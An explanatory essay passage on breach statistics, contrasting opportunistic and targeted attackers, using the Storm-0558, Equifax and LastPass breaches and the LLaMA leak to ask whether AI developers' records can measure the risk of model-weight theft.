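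An opportunistic attacker wants any victim, so he tries a method on many companies and moves on when it fails. A targeted attacker wants something that one company has, and keeps looking for a way in. Suppose a company has ten possible attack paths, and some of them are open. The chance of a breach depends on how many paths the attackers try:

| Open paths | One attacker tries 1 path at random | Ten attackers each try 1 path at random | One attacker tries 3 different paths | One attacker tries all 10 |
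|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 10% | 65% | 30% | 100% |
| 2 | 20% | 89% | 53% | 100% |
| 5 | 50% | 99.9% | 92% | 100% |

The share of closed paths predicts the risk exactly when an attacker tries only one path. When an attacker tries all ten and five are open, the risk doesn't fall until the company closes all five. The second column shows that the number of attackers matters as well as their patience, because a company that faces enough opportunists in a year is nearly as exposed as one that faces a single determined thief.

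Storm-0558 behaved like the attacker in the last column. Security researchers have followed the group for more than 20 years, and the Cyber Safety Review Board reports that investigators have linked it to a break-in at Google in 2009 and the theft of login secrets from the security company RSA in 2011. The hackers who broke into Google looked for the source code of companies' login systems, the engineers who worked on it and where the companies kept their keys. A thief like that doesn't care how many controls a company meets elsewhere. At LastPass, too, the second victim was one of only four people with the decryption key.

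But the two types of attacker can use the same methods. The Equifax attack began with a scan that could have found any company with the same flaw, yet in 2020 US prosecutors charged four members of China's military with the breach. Basic controls therefore matter even for a developer that worries mainly about attacks by states.

Even for opportunistic attacks, a simple comparison between controls and breaches can mislead. Suppose small companies each face one serious attack a year, which succeeds 5% of the time. Large companies have better controls, so an attack on them succeeds only 1% of the time, but they face ten a year. Their yearly risk is:

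1 − 0.99^10 = 9.6%

In the raw data, the better-protected companies would suffer almost twice as many breaches, and someone might conclude that controls don't work. A fair study has to compare companies that face similar attacks, but most failed attempts go unrecorded.

Organizations that watch their systems closely discover more breaches. In the Microsoft case, the US State Department was the first of the 22 affected organizations to notice anything. It had paid extra for detailed logs and written its own rule to detect unusual mailbox access. Few if any of the others had bought the same logs, and only Microsoft could identify most of the victims. If the State Department had not looked, the intrusion might have gone on much longer, and a count of known breaches would have made all 22 organizations appear safer than they were.

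The accuracy of an insurer's data also depends on customers knowing the state of their own controls. Equifax could have told an insurer in good faith, but wrongly, that it inspected encrypted traffic. If enough customers make this kind of mistake, an effective control will look weak in the statistics, because some of the companies that claim to have it don't.

### Can the record of AI companies settle it?

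There are too few known thefts of model weights for statistics. The expert survey that found no publicly confirmed theft as of December 2025 is consistent with a low risk, but also with a fairly high one. Suppose ten leading developers had each gone three years without losing their weights, which makes 30 developer-years. If the true risk for each were 9.5% a year, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing no theft in that time:

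(1 − 0.095)^30 = 0.05

The data would therefore hardly distinguish a risk of 1% a year from one of 8%, and would be even less able to show whether weakest-link or aggregate scores predict thefts better. Undetected thefts would weaken the data further.

The 2023 leak of Meta's LLaMA model, which RAND lists, happened much more simply than the three breaches. Meta had given the weights to outside researchers who applied for them, and a copy soon appeared online. When many people hold a usable copy, one careless or dishonest recipient can leak it. If a developer gives copies to 500 people and each has a 1% chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak is 99.3%, however well the developer guards its own servers.

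In the Mythos Preview incident, by contrast, one gap let outsiders use a model, but no one has reported that they copied its weights.

Some lessons from the three breaches apply to weights better than others. The Equifax attackers took their data in small pieces over 76 days, mixed in with normal traffic. Under the limit of 400 kilobytes an hour in RAND's example, a thief could copy about 730 megabytes in 76 days, less than a thousandth of a one-terabyte set of weights. One advanced control on the path the data took could therefore have made up for a missed update, a broken inspection device and stolen passwords, if the attackers couldn't switch it off. The same limit would have helped Microsoft little, because a signing key is small enough to send in a single message, and it would not have helped LastPass unless it also covered the backup at Amazon.
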